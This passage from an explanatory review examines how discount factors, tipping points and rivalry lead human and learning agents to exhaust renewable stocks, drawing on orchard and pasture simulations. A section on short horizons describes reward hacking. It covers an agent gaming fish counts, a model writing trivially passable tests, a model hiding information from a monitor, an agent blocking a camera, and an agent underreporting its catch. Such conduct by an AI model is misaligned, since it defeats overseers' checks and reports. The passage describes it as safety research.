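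The agent at first spent more on protection and earned less than the fixed rule, but overtook it by about the 200th step. It kept most of the 100 simulated ecosystems a little further from the tipping point and rescued most of those that crossed it, but gave up on three that had declined too far. The fixed rule was a weak comparison because it left the ecosystems so close to the tipping point that random shocks eventually pushed most of them past it. Even so, the learning agent accepted lower earnings early on to avoid a later collapse.

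### When nobody knows where the tipping point is

In the two-state model, every step of heavy use carries the same risk, so an agent that has survived 50 steps is no safer than before. With an unknown tipping point, the risk depends on whether the stock falls lower than it has before. If a fish stock once fell to 300 tonnes and recovered, its tipping point is probably lower than that, so fishing it down to 300 tonnes again should add no risk, but fishing it down to 290 would.

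*A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026, first released in October 2025) solves this problem for a resource that also fluctuates at random. The harvester knows only how likely each possible tipping point is. Crossing it irreversibly changes the resource into a less valuable one. The paper shows that the best decision depends only on the current stock and the lowest level it has ever reached.

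When the stock is at its lowest level so far, one of three things is true:

1. The harvester should let the stock grow, and harvest only what exceeds an upper limit. That limit depends on the lowest level reached.
2. The harvester should take a large amount at once and then follow the first plan.
3. No best plan exists. The harvester would like to reduce the stock to a certain level in one go, but only if the tipping point is lower still. A single large harvest might overshoot it, so the harvester does better to reduce the stock gradually and stop if it tips. Doing this faster is always slightly better, so there is no best speed.

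A simple version of the example stock, without random fluctuations, shows the effect of discounting. Fishing costs nothing and the price of fish is fixed. The owner starts with a full stock, can catch any amount at once, and believes the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 500 tonnes. The table gives the stock the owner aims to keep.

| Discount rate δ | No tipping point | Remaining fish die if the stock tips | Remaining fish stop breeding but can still be caught |
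|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| 2% | 300 | 500 | 400 |
| 3% | 200 | 0 | 267 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If tipping kills the remaining fish, a patient owner keeps the stock at 500 tonnes to avoid any risk. Above a discount rate of 2.5%, the owner catches everything at once, because holding 500 tonnes is then worth less than selling the whole stock. The danger therefore makes a patient owner more careful, but it also halves the discount rate at which depleting the stock becomes optimal. A known minimum viable stock lowered that rate in much the same way.

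If the owner can still sell the remaining fish after a collapse, the collapse costs less and becomes worth risking. At a discount rate of 2%, the owner fishes the stock down to 400 tonnes and accepts a 20% chance of collapse. At 3%, the owner accepts a 47% chance.

Random fluctuations make caution less reliable, because a bad year can push a stock to a new low even if nobody fishes it. Other models that Décamps and colleagues cite include a delay between crossing a tipping point and seeing the effects. A stock that seems to have survived at 300 tonnes may then already have tipped.

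## Which discount factor should a learning agent have?

The discount factor γ can determine whether an agent keeps a stock or exhausts it, yet designers often choose it for reasons unrelated to the stock. A suitable value depends on how much the stock grows during one of the agent's steps. Designers can also drop the discount factor and maximise something else, such as the long-run average catch. Raising γ has drawbacks, because it can slow learning, and some AI safety researchers want agents to look only one step ahead.

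### Why designers discount

A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the total of an endless stream of rewards finite, which helps guarantee that learning algorithms converge. A lower γ also makes training more stable, because each estimate depends less on other uncertain estimates. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, note that researchers have come to treat γ as another setting to tune.

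Other reasons for discounting come from the task. If a task has a 2% chance of ending at each step, a reward one step away has a 98% chance of arriving, so a γ of 0.98 weights that reward correctly. A designer may also discount because the people who will benefit prefer to benefit sooner.

A discount factor has the same effect on the agent's calculation whatever the reason for choosing it. Suppose an engineer lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.95 because training is unstable at 0.99. An agent harvesting the example stock will now take all 1,000 tonnes instead of leaving 399, even though the engineer made no judgement about the value of future fish.

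Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and act when the two rates are equal. They trace discount rates to causes such as danger, depreciation and impatience, whose effects add up. An owner who could earn 2% a year elsewhere and has a 2% yearly chance of losing the fishery should discount at about 4%. A γ chosen only to stabilize training reflects no such cause. With γ = 0.95 per year, the agent acts as though the fishery had a 5% chance of closing every year.

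Even a real danger may not justify discounting. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare the risk of one person's death with the risk of human extinction. A selfish person discounts for both. A family line that replaces each generation with another of the same size discounts only for extinction, because descendants can still benefit after a person dies. Similarly, an operator might replace a harvesting agent with a newer one next year, but would still benefit from the fish the old agent leaves. The risk of losing the whole fishery is therefore a reason to lower γ, but the chance of replacing the agent is not.

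Dangers that the harvest itself creates do not belong in γ either. Suppose the owner's discount rate is 2%, and the example stock has a 3% yearly risk of dying out whenever it is below 400 tonnes. If the designer adds the two rates, the agent discounts at 5% and sells everything for 1,000. If the agent instead treats the risk as dependent on the size of the stock, it keeps 400 tonnes and avoids the danger. That plan is worth 1,200 at the owner's rate. Growiec and Prettner describe a similar trap for society, in which a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

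### The length of a step

An agent with a γ of 0.99 conserves a stock that grows by up to 5% per step, because 0.99 × 1.05 is about 1.04, which is more than 1. If an engineer divides each step into ten so that the agent can react faster, but leaves γ at 0.99, growth per step falls to about 0.5%. Exhausting the stock then becomes optimal, because 0.99 × 1.005 is about 0.995, which is less than 1. The stock can grow as fast as before in real time, but the agent now discounts future rewards ten times as often.

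| Decisions per original step | Highest growth between decisions | Weight of a reward one original step away | Stock left after each harvest (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.990 | 399 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.980 | 298 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 0.961 | 96 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.951 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.904 | 0 |

The engineer can keep the agent's patience the same by replacing γ with its tenth root, about 0.999. The agent then leaves about 399 tonnes again. Keeping γ the same when the agent acts less often is also a mistake, because it makes the agent more patient.

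Bayraktar, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Discounted and Ergodic Control of Diffusion Processes*, built this correction into a version of Q-learning by using the earlier exponential formula to tie γ to the time between decisions. They tested it on a randomly fluctuating logistic population that the agent could harvest or restock. The agent was penalized for letting the population stray from K/2 and for large interventions. With the correction, acting more often brought the population closer to K/2, though the agent also received a finer view of the population at the same time, which may explain some of the improvement.

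### How close to 1 is close enough?

For a sole harvester of a logistic stock with no harvesting costs, the share of the maximum sustainable yield that discounting gives up in the long run is:

((1/γ − 1)/r)²

Here r is the intrinsic growth rate per step. The loss is small at first because the growth curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a stock slightly below K/2 yields almost as much as one at K/2. If the formula gives 1 or more, the agent exhausts the stock.

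| Intrinsic growth rate per step | Agent exhausts the stock at or below | γ that keeps 90% of the maximum yield | γ that keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.556 | 0.798 | 0.926 |
| 40% | 0.714 | 0.888 | 0.962 |
| 5% | 0.952 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| 0.5% | 0.9950 | 0.9984 | 0.9995 |

A discount factor (γ) of 0.99 is more than high enough to give an agent reason to conserve a stock that grows by 40% per step, but too low for one that grows by 0.5%.

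The harvesting simulation by Barfuss and Mann used a growth rate of 0.8 and a γ of 0.9, and the formula gives a loss of 1.9% for these values. In their versions with eight and nine possible stock sizes, the best discounted policy earned about 2% less per step than the best average-reward policy. The close match may be partly luck, because their agent could choose among only three harvests, and the versions with six and seven sizes, described earlier, fit the formula less well. Their stock could always regrow, even from zero, so these figures measure only the loss from degrading the stock, not from exhausting it.

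A γ very close to 1 makes learning slower. Suppose an agent's value estimates are all too high by the same amount. Updating every estimate once, with perfect information about rewards and growth, multiplies the error by γ. Halving the error takes about 14 such updates at a γ of 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Real agents also learn from noisy samples, which slows learning further.

Patience can reduce performance when an agent has poor information. Barfuss and Mann trained agents to find a goal in a small grid. An agent that could see its exact position did best with a high γ. An agent that could sense only whether there were walls immediately to its east and west earned more with a lower γ and more random behaviour. Barfuss and Mann suggest that distant rewards are a poor guide for an agent that does not know where it is.

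Giving this agent a memory of its last action or observation halved the gap between its best achievable reward and the fully informed agent's, and moved its best settings closer to that agent's. A harvester that sees only its latest catch may have the same difficulty. It might then need better surveys or a record of past catches before its γ is raised.

### Maximising the average catch

The average-reward criterion, which has no γ, ranks policies by their total reward over T steps divided by T, in the limit as T goes to infinity. A single catch of 1,000 tonnes averages 1 tonne per step over 1,000 steps, 0.001 tonnes over a million, and zero in the limit. Holding the example stock at 500 tonnes yields an average of 12.5 tonnes per step. Ekström, Mata and Saarinen (2026) point out in *Resource Extraction from a Stochastic Population with Harvesting Quotas* that any strategy that depletes the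 population is automatically sub-optimal under this criterion. This holds only if the stock can sustain some catch, because every policy averages zero if the population will die out whatever the agent does.

A harvester may not hold back even when the stock is protected from permanent depletion. Ekström and colleagues study a randomly fluctuating population and a harvester whose maximum catch rate depends on the size of the stock. The best policy is usually to harvest at the maximum rate when the stock is above some threshold and to stop when it is below. But the threshold can be zero, in which case the harvester never stops. They prove this for populations that survive constant harvesting and keep gaining animals even when almost none are left, as a population with steady immigration might.

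The criterion also gives no weight to anything that happens within a finite period. Suppose an agent takes over the example stock at 100 tonnes. It could close the fishery for about 44 years, until the stock reaches 500 tonnes, and then catch 12.5 tonnes a year. Or it could catch 4.5 tonnes a year for the next thousand years and rebuild the stock afterwards. Between the end of the closure and the end of the thousand years, the first plan yields almost three times the catch. But both plans have a long-run average of 12.5 tonnes a year, so an average-reward agent has no reason to prefer the first.

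A γ just below 1 avoids this indifference because it still gives some weight to when the catch arrives. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that, in tasks with finitely many states and actions, the best discounted policy also maximises the average once γ is close enough to 1. Bayraktar and colleagues prove a related result for randomly fluctuating systems that vary continuously. They also present a learning algorithm that targets the average directly. The algorithm converges, but they have not yet proved that the policy it learns is close to optimal for the original system.

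In their logistic simulation, the long-run average cost fell as they raised the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.95 per step. This is weak evidence about depletion. The example does not meet the conditions of their theorem on averages, and the agent had nothing to gain from overharvesting because its penalty was lowest at K/2.

Even without discounting, an agent may still accept repeated collapses or overharvest a shared stock, as the previous two sections explained.

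### Discount rates that fall with delay

Fedus and colleagues tried to bring agents closer to people and animals, whose discount rates tend to fall as the delay grows. A common description is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at delay t a weight of:

1/(1 + kt)

The constant k sets the initial discount rate. If k is 0.1 a year, the rate is 10% at first, 5% for rewards 10 years away, and 2% for rewards 40 years away.

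This pattern can be a sensible response to an unknown risk. If an agent faces a constant and known risk that the task will end, it should discount exponentially. If the risk is constant but unknown, the agent has to average over the possible risks. Fedus and colleagues cite a 1998 proof by the biologist Peter Sozou that when the possible risks follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt). The discount rate falls with delay because a task that lasts 40 years probably had a low risk of ending from the start.

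Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its preferences over time. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, many people would take $1 million now over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365.

The same reversal can undo a conservation plan. Suppose a marine reserve will hold 100 tonnes of fish in year 40 and 104.5 tonnes in year 41, and an agent with a k of 0.1 can empty it in either year. Today, the agent values the larger catch at 20.5 and the smaller one at 20, so it plans to wait. When year 40 arrives, the larger catch is a year away and worth only 95, so the agent takes the 100 tonnes. An agent like this can end up emptying every stock it had planned to spare.

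The reversal depends on the agent restarting its discount schedule in year 40. If the agent discounts because it is uncertain about the danger, 40 safe years are evidence that the danger is low. An agent that learned from this evidence would discount the next year by only 2% and keep to its plan. Hyperbolic discounting therefore does little to protect a stock unless the agent updates its estimate of the danger or cannot revise its plans.

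Fedus and colleagues built a hyperbolic agent by having it learn separate values for many discount factors and then combining them. Learning values over several horizons at once often improved scores in Atari games, even without hyperbolic discounting. This might also help an agent that needs a long horizon to conserve a stock, but results from video games are weak evidence for that.

### How much should later people's catches count?

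Fish that an agent leaves today may feed people who are not yet born, so choosing γ for a long-lived fishery also raises an ethical question. Economists often split the discount rate into two parts, as Lampert (2019) does in *Over-exploitation of natural resources is followed by inevitable declines in economic growth*:

δ = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, discounts later welfare simply because it comes later.

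The dispute is mainly about ρ. Lampert describes one camp that bases it on people's own preferences and arrives at about 3% a year, and another that sets it near zero out of fairness between generations. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, the first view gives a discount rate of 5% and the second gives 2%. In the earlier example with free fishing, an agent that discounts at 5% empties the stock, while one that discounts at 2% keeps 300 tonnes.

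Discounting makes an even bigger difference over long periods. Lampert calculates that a loss of $1 million in 100 years counts as about $50,000 today at a discount rate of 3%, and only about $2,500 at 6%. The Stern report on climate change used a lower rate than earlier major assessments and called for radical emission cuts. Most of its critics attacked its discount rate rather than its damage estimates.

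It is difficult to base ρ on people's preferences because they vary with how researchers measure them. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted by about 33% a year on average, while economic models typically use about 5%. Someone's impatience about their own money is also a weak reason to give other people's welfare less weight. But a rate near zero can require large sacrifices from people alive now, such as closing a depleted fishery for 44 years. The risk of human extinction justifies a small positive ρ without treating later people as less important, because some of them may never exist.

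Lampert adds that the discount rate depends on how a society uses its resources. In his model, the world consists of many regions, which managers can either harvest sustainably or degrade permanently by taking more at once. Some regions have a single manager, while others are open to everyone. Overharvesting in the open regions keeps consumption growing and the discount rate high for a while. Once those regions are degraded, the supply of natural goods falls, so an extra unit of them adds more to welfare, and the discount rate drops sharply.

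Lampert proves that total discounting over a long enough period is no higher than it would have been with sustainable harvesting throughout. So the more society overharvests today, the less policymakers should discount the far future. If overharvesting keeps the rate one percentage point too high for 70 years, counting both past and expected years, natural goods in the far future are worth at least twice what a calculation that ignores the later drop in the rate would give.

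The size of this correction depends on how scarce natural goods are assumed to become relative to others. The correction disappears if technology raises the yield of natural resources as fast as it raises other production. It applies to the world economy rather than to a single fishery, which is too small to affect the discount rate. A designer could still give an agent the same problem by basing γ on today's rate and using it for catches a century away.

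### Why some safety researchers favour short horizons

An agent must care about later rewards to save fish, but this also gives it more reason to pursue plans its designers would not want. Such plans can involve reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. Suppose inspectors count fish at fixed sites and set each year's catch limit from the result. An agent with a long horizon might spare the fish near those sites for several years, so that the limit rises, and then take far more elsewhere without any single harvest looking suspicious.

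*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, that removes the incentive for such multi-step plans. The agent maximises only the reward for its current step, as if γ were 0. Part of that reward is approval from an overseer, who judges how useful the action is likely to be later. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer can foresee and endorse.

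They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate high-quality tests. In the second, a model reviewing loan applications learned under ordinary training to pass on the applicant's nationality in a form that a monitor missed. In the third, an agent in a grid world learned under ordinary training to block a camera to score twice. MONA prevented the multi-step trick in all three settings.

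The method itself creates the conflict with conservation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current situation and reward, but not any later state or reward. In a fishery, the fish left for next year are part of a later state. Without the approval, an agent rewarded for its catch would take as much as it could at every step, however fast the stock grew.

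### Could approval protect a shared stock?

An overseer could restore the missing incentive by approving of fish left in the water. Suppose a MONA agent leaves s tonnes of a stock of size x, and the overseer's approval equals 0.99 times the stock it expects at the next step. The agent then maximises:

x − s + 0.99(s + G(s))

In the example stock, the best choice is to leave 399 tonnes, as an ordinary agent with a γ of 0.99 would. The overseer provides the foresight, so the agent never has to plan beyond the current harvest.

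Approval could also help when agents share a stock. When ten ordinary agents share one, each can expect to catch only about a tenth of the fish it spares. If the overseer gives every agent approval for the whole expected stock, an agent gets full credit for sparing a fish at once, whoever catches it later. Each agent then has a reason to stop fishing when 399 tonnes remain, however many others there are.

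This protection depends on the accuracy of the overseer's forecast. If the overseer believes the stock can grow by at most 1% per step when the true figure is 5%, its approval for leaving a tonne is always less than the reward for catching it, and the agents exhaust the stock. An ordinary agent with a γ of 0.99 could learn the true growth rate from experience and conserve the stock. However, Farquhar and colleagues found that the overseer's foresight can work well even when it is noisy.

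If the overseer counted the fish a year later and rewarded the agent for the result, the agent would again have a reason to manipulate the count. Another of their experiments showed that multi-step reward hacking can return when approval depends on the outcomes of the agent's actions. MONA also does not prevent single-step reward hacking, so an agent might underreport today's catch if that won more approval.

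None of the three main test settings in the MONA paper included a renewable resource or several agents drawing on the same stock. The results support the claim that short horizons can prevent multi-step reward hacking, but they do not show whether an overseer's approval can replace patience in a fishery. Farquhar and colleagues advised in 2025 against training current systems with MONA, because it may also stop agents from finding good strategies that the overseer does not understand.

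## Do agents trained by trial and error exhaust stocks in simulation?

Groups of learning agents often deplete a shared stock in simulation, but impatience alone rarely explains it. In the best-known experiments, the discount factor γ is high enough that a lone harvester would do better by preserving the stock. Results for lone agents are mixed. One learned to harvest an orchard sustainably, while others exhausted a slow-growing pasture and starved. No known experiment changes only γ and measures how much of a depletable stock survives.

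### Twelve agents in an orchard

Most later work builds on the orchard experiment by Perolat and colleagues. Twelve agents move around a grid on which some squares can grow apples. An agent collects an apple by stepping onto its square, which earns one unit of reward. At each time step, an empty apple square regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

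| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

A patch that loses its last apple stays bare until the orchard resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent sees only the area around it and learns from its own rewards. The agents use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, with γ set to 0.99. They can also fire a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 25 steps. Firing earns no reward and takes time away from harvesting.

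Perolat and colleagues measured the group's behaviour in four ways:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when everyone collects the same amount.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest scores about 500, and an early rush scores less.
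- Peace is the average number of agents that are in play.

During roughly the first 900 episodes, while apples were still plentiful, the group collected almost as many as it ever would. The agents soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit.

The harvest then collapsed. At its lowest point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had at the start, when its agents moved at random, and the orchard was bare by about step 500. The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

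### Why discounting cannot explain the collapse

A small patch shows what a lone harvester with the same γ should do. Suppose five apple squares form a plus sign, so that each is within two squares of all the others. The harvester takes two apples and leaves three. Each empty square then has a 5% chance of regrowing per step, so the patch yields an average of 0.1 apples per step. At a γ of 0.99, that income is worth:

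0.1 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 9.9 apples

Taking the last three apples now would bring a reward of only 3. Left in place, they produce growth of 3.3% per step, and an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 needs growth of just 1.0% for leaving them to be worthwhile. Stripping the patch is the best plan only if γ is below about 0.96. In larger patches, a remaining apple can have more empty squares around it, which strengthens the case for leaving apples unpicked.

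The lone agent in the same study trained on a map where even a player moving at random sometimes removed every apple. It learned a nearly optimal route that kept the apples growing, which is consistent with the calculation. Discounting alone therefore cannot explain why twelve agents with the same γ stripped the larger orchard.

Sharing can explain why agents deplete the apples. If twelve agents are equally likely to reach each new apple, an agent that leaves three apples in the small patch can expect to get only about 0.8 apples in return, even if all the others leave those three too.

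### Recovery through exclusion

The orchard recovered because the agents learned to remove one another with the beam. When apples were scarce, an agent that tagged a rival could take the apples the rival would have collected. Agents later learned to tag rivals even when apples were plentiful. With some agents always out of play, the rest could harvest quickly without emptying the orchard.

When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and the final sustainability score was much lower. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which studies the same kind of game, attributes the recovery to agents excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint. The experiment without the beam supports that interpretation.

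In another test, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to guard a territory, which made it close to a sole owner, and it kept the apples there healthy. It collected more than the other agents, which generally depleted the rest of the map.

Walls made territories easier to defend and increased inequality. On maps where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. If one region was also more productive than the rest, the other agents never caught up.

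Too much exclusion can also reduce what the group collects. Late in training, agents that used the beam earned more than those that didn't, whatever the mix of the two, so every agent had a reason to use it. But the group collected the most when seven of the twelve agents did not use it. One reviewer of the paper by Perolat and colleagues thought the graph showed a peak at six.

### The orchard in Melting Pot

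*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) includes the orchard in Melting Pot, a collection of games that tests how well trained agents deal with unfamiliar partners. Sixteen agents share the open version of the map, again with a γ of 0.99. Apples regrow more slowly than in the original, with a chance per step of 0.1% if one apple is nearby, 0.5% if two are, and 2.5% if three or more are.

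A lone harvester should still preserve the five-square patch, but the advantage of doing so is smaller. Leaving three apples yields 0.05 apples per step, which is worth 4.95 apples at a γ of 0.99. Because this is a growth rate of 1.7% per step, the harvester would strip the patch if γ were below about 0.984.

The Melting Pot paper states that a lone agent has no incentive to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of an episode. Discounting can create such an incentive. In the five-square patch, a single remaining apple takes about 250 steps on average to produce a second. At a γ of 0.99, leaving it is worth about 0.84 apples, so the agent does better by taking it. A well-trained agent would stop at three, but an agent that has already taken too many may have reason to take the rest.

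In the open orchard, agents rewarded only for their own apples collected about 16 each per episode, while agents moving at random collected about 30. When Leibo and colleagues trained agents to maximise the group's average reward instead, they collected 51 to 66 each. The discount factor γ and the regrowth rule were the same in both cases, so this is strong evidence that rivalry caused most of the loss.

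In a closed version of the map, which has rooms of apples that a single agent can defend, self-interested agents collected 51 to 99 apples each. Defensible territory seems to help, as it did in the original orchard, although the two maps also differ in layout.

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) tested updated agents with the same γ, training each for a billion steps. Agents that shared rewards again did best on the open map, and also on a map where defending a room takes two agents. Across all the games, however, they did worse than self-interested agents, partly because a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions helped.

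*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trains agents to favour actions that also benefit others. In one test, five of these agents shared six apple bushes with two unfamiliar, exploitative agents. The five kept more bushes alive for longer than agents trained by a standard method, with or without shared rewards. This comparison relies on example episodes, so it does not establish the size of the effect.

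### When the learning method makes the difference

The learning method can change the outcome even when γ is fixed. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced both the collapse and the recovery with deep Q-learning. They then trained five agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that updates an agent's policy from its most recent experience. With a γ of 0.99, the PPO agents learned to overharvest and never recovered, even after long training and with a range of other settings.

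Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO agents get stuck because their data come from their current behaviour. Once every agent is greedy, none of them sees what a healthy orchard can produce. Deep Q-learning also replays older experiences, which may include episodes from before the collapse. Another possibility is that the PPO agents never learned to exclude rivals, since the original recovery depended on the beam.

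*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) adds to the evidence that learning matters. The study compared several ways of making agents care about one another with a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward. In the Melting Pot orchard, the control produced the highest welfare score, and its worst-off agent did better than the worst-off agent under any other method. If the control multiplies every reward by the same positive number, it does not change which policy is best or make agents more patient or considerate, so its advantage must come from easier learning.

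Rivalry still matters in other recent versions of the game. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured the rewards in a two-agent orchard and found that they resembled a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent gains by being greedy whatever the other does. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), independent learners' harvest peaked and then declined, leaving hardly any apples. Agents that disliked inequality did no better, but agents with both altruistic and fairness preferences kept harvesting.

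Some studies measure the catch and not the stock. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) reports that its agents, trained so that each has little to gain by changing its behaviour alone, avoided collapse. But its "sustainability index" multiplies the group's total reward by a measure of equality, so agents could score well by stripping the orchard early and dividing a large catch evenly. The paper on self-referenced preferences warns about the same problem with total reward, so it reports a separate measure of sustainability.

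### Lone agents in a pasture

When a lone agent depletes a stock, competition cannot be the cause, so the cause must be discounting or a failure to learn. Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis (2024), in *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem*, tested agents alone and in groups of ten. The resource was a pasture that started with 500 units per agent and grew by 0.5% per step.

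An agent starts with 100 units of energy, uses 2 per step to stay alive, and can gather up to 5 per step. Its reward is the logarithm of its current energy. In the simplest version, it chooses at each step between a greedy action, which always gathers, and a moderate action, which gathers only if the agent has less than 50 units of energy.

A lone agent that is always moderate can live indefinitely. One that is always greedy empties the pasture at about step 139, then lives on its reserves until about step 397. If a greedy agent switches to moderation within roughly the first hundred steps, the pasture can still recover.

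The agents had to learn this within a single life. Payne and colleagues tested two learning methods:

- Neuro-evolution gives each agent a population of 30 small neural networks. It favours the networks that have earned the most reward and combines them to make new ones.
- The other method is a version of deep Q-learning, which updates its network after every step.

Over 30 runs, lone agents using neuro-evolution quickly became greedy, emptied the pasture and died. Those using Q-learning took longer to become greedy, and 16% survived all 1,000 steps. Payne and colleagues call these survivors lucky, because they lived only because they failed to learn the greedy strategy. In groups of ten, all the agents died under both methods.

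As a remedy, they tested adding a component called long short-term memory to the agents' networks. It processed the last 25 observations and so could detect that the pasture was shrinking. The agents also had a wider choice of actions, with three levels of moderation.

Lone agents with memory often learned to harvest sustainably. Neuro-evolution agents started out greedy but cut back when the stock fell, and Q-learning agents were moderate in most runs. Most lone agents with the same wider choice of actions but no memory still became greedy and died.

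Memory helped groups much less. Ten agents using neuro-evolution with memory survived in only 14% of runs. A group of ten started with the same amount of pasture per agent as a lone agent, which suggests that sharing the pasture caused the difference. But the groups had to survive for 3,000 steps and the lone agents for only 1,000, which may exaggerate the difference.

### Impatience or failed learning?

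Impatience is enough to explain why the lone agents using neuro-evolution died. According to Payne and colleagues, these agents had an incentive to maximise only their immediate reward. This amounts to a discount factor (γ) of 0, which gives them no reason to save any pasture.

The paper gives no discount factor (γ) for the Q-learning agents. With this reward, always being greedy yields a higher discounted return than always being moderate unless γ is above about 0.997. At 0.99, the usual setting in the orchard experiments, a perfectly trained agent choosing between those two strategies would also empty the pasture. The "lucky" survivors fit this explanation, since an agent that learns poorly can spare a stock even when exhausting it would yield a higher return.

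Failed learning may still have played a part. Memory changed what lone agents did without changing their reward, so some of them had probably missed the signs of decline. An earlier study of the same pasture found that a lone agent became moderate after dying in a few episodes. That agent could learn from its deaths, but its training also favoured networks that earned more reward over a whole life. The result therefore doesn't show whether the extra experience or the more patient objective helped.

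The table compares the growth available to a lone harvester with the growth it needs, which is 1/γ − 1 at a given γ. The orchard figures are for the five-square patch.

| Experiment | Growth available per step | Growth needed per step | Would a lone harvester keep the stock? | What trained agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original orchard, γ = 0.99 | 3.3% | 1.0% | Yes | A lone agent kept it; twelve stripped it until they learned to exclude rivals |
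| Melting Pot open orchard, γ = 0.99 | 1.7% | 1.0% | Yes, by a smaller margin | Sixteen self-interested agents collected about half as much as random ones |
| Pasture, immediate reward only | 0.5% | No growth is enough | No | Lone agents and groups of ten emptied it |
| Pasture, Q-learning, if γ = 0.99 | 0.5% | 1.0% | No | 84% of lone agents died, as did all groups of ten |

Discounting alone is therefore enough to explain depletion only in the pasture. Something else, most likely rivalry, must have caused the depletion in the orchards, with the learning method affecting whether agents recovered from it.

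### Experiments that vary the discount factor

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) varied γ in agents trained on a game called Gathering, in which two agents collected apples and could temporarily remove each other with a beam. More patient agents (those with a higher γ) used the beam more, probably because using it takes time immediately and brings extra apples only later. When apples were very abundant, agents did not learn to attack at any γ, since removing a rival gained them nothing.

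The same pattern appeared in a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase prey and earn more if they are close together when it is caught. Wolves that were more patient hunted alone more often. The paper shows these effects as curves but gives no single figure for their size.

Neither game tests whether patience prevents depletion. In Gathering, each apple reappears after a fixed time no matter how many others remain, so the agents cannot exhaust the supply.

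The finding still matters for the orchard, where using the beam against rivals protected the stock. A higher γ could preserve apples there by making agents more willing to attack, even if none of them became more restrained. An experimenter would have to disable the beam to isolate the effect of patience on harvesting.

Perolat and colleagues came closer to the missing test. They put agents with a γ of 0.9 in the same orchard as agents with a γ of 0.99, values on either side of the 0.96 threshold for the five-square patch, and plotted each type's rewards for different mixes. But the researchers draw no conclusion from the plot, and rewards alone do not show how many apples were left. In a mixed group, impatient agents can also take what patient ones spare, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of impatience from those of rivalry.

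Other experiments vary γ without giving agents a reason to deplete a stock. They include Barfuss and Mann's navigation task and Bayraktar and colleagues' population model, both from the previous section. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gave language-model agents discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 in a game about donating to others, with no stock to protect. Most models cooperated more at higher discount factors.

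Changing the growth rate could test the same theory, because a lone harvester's incentive to deplete depends on how growth compares with discounting. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020) tested seven regeneration rates, from 0.1 down to 0.03, in a simulated water system. At the lower rates, agents that could communicate showed less restraint than agents that only shared local information. If the rates represent proportional growth per step, a lone harvester with a γ above about 0.97 would preserve the water even at the slowest rate. The agents also shared the supply, so their behaviour reflects coordination as well as patience.

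Training a lone agent in the original orchard would be a cleaner test. The theory predicts that a well-trained agent will preserve the apples in five-square patches at a γ of 0.99 and strip the patches bare at 0.95. If the agent stripped them at both values, the depletion at 0.99 would have to be due to a failure to learn.

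## Do language-model agents exhaust shared stocks, and is impatience the cause?

Groups of language-model agents often exhaust shared stocks, even stocks that regrow so fast that a sole owner would exhaust them only if extremely impatient. Some newer models do better when all agents are equal and the resource is plentiful, but their groups still fail when the resource is scarce, power is unequal or the group is large. In one 2026 experiment, agents drained an energy reserve much as impatient rivals would. Rivalry, poor planning and an incomplete description of the reserve could also explain that result, and they fit the rest of the evidence better than impatience does.

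### Inferring patience from behaviour

In most earlier simulations, engineers set each agent's discount factor. A language model in a harvesting game usually has none. It receives a description of the stock and outputs a catch. Its training may have involved a discount factor, but that doesn't directly affect how it trades off a fish now against a fish next month. Researchers can only compare its catches with those calculated for a harvester with a known discount factor.

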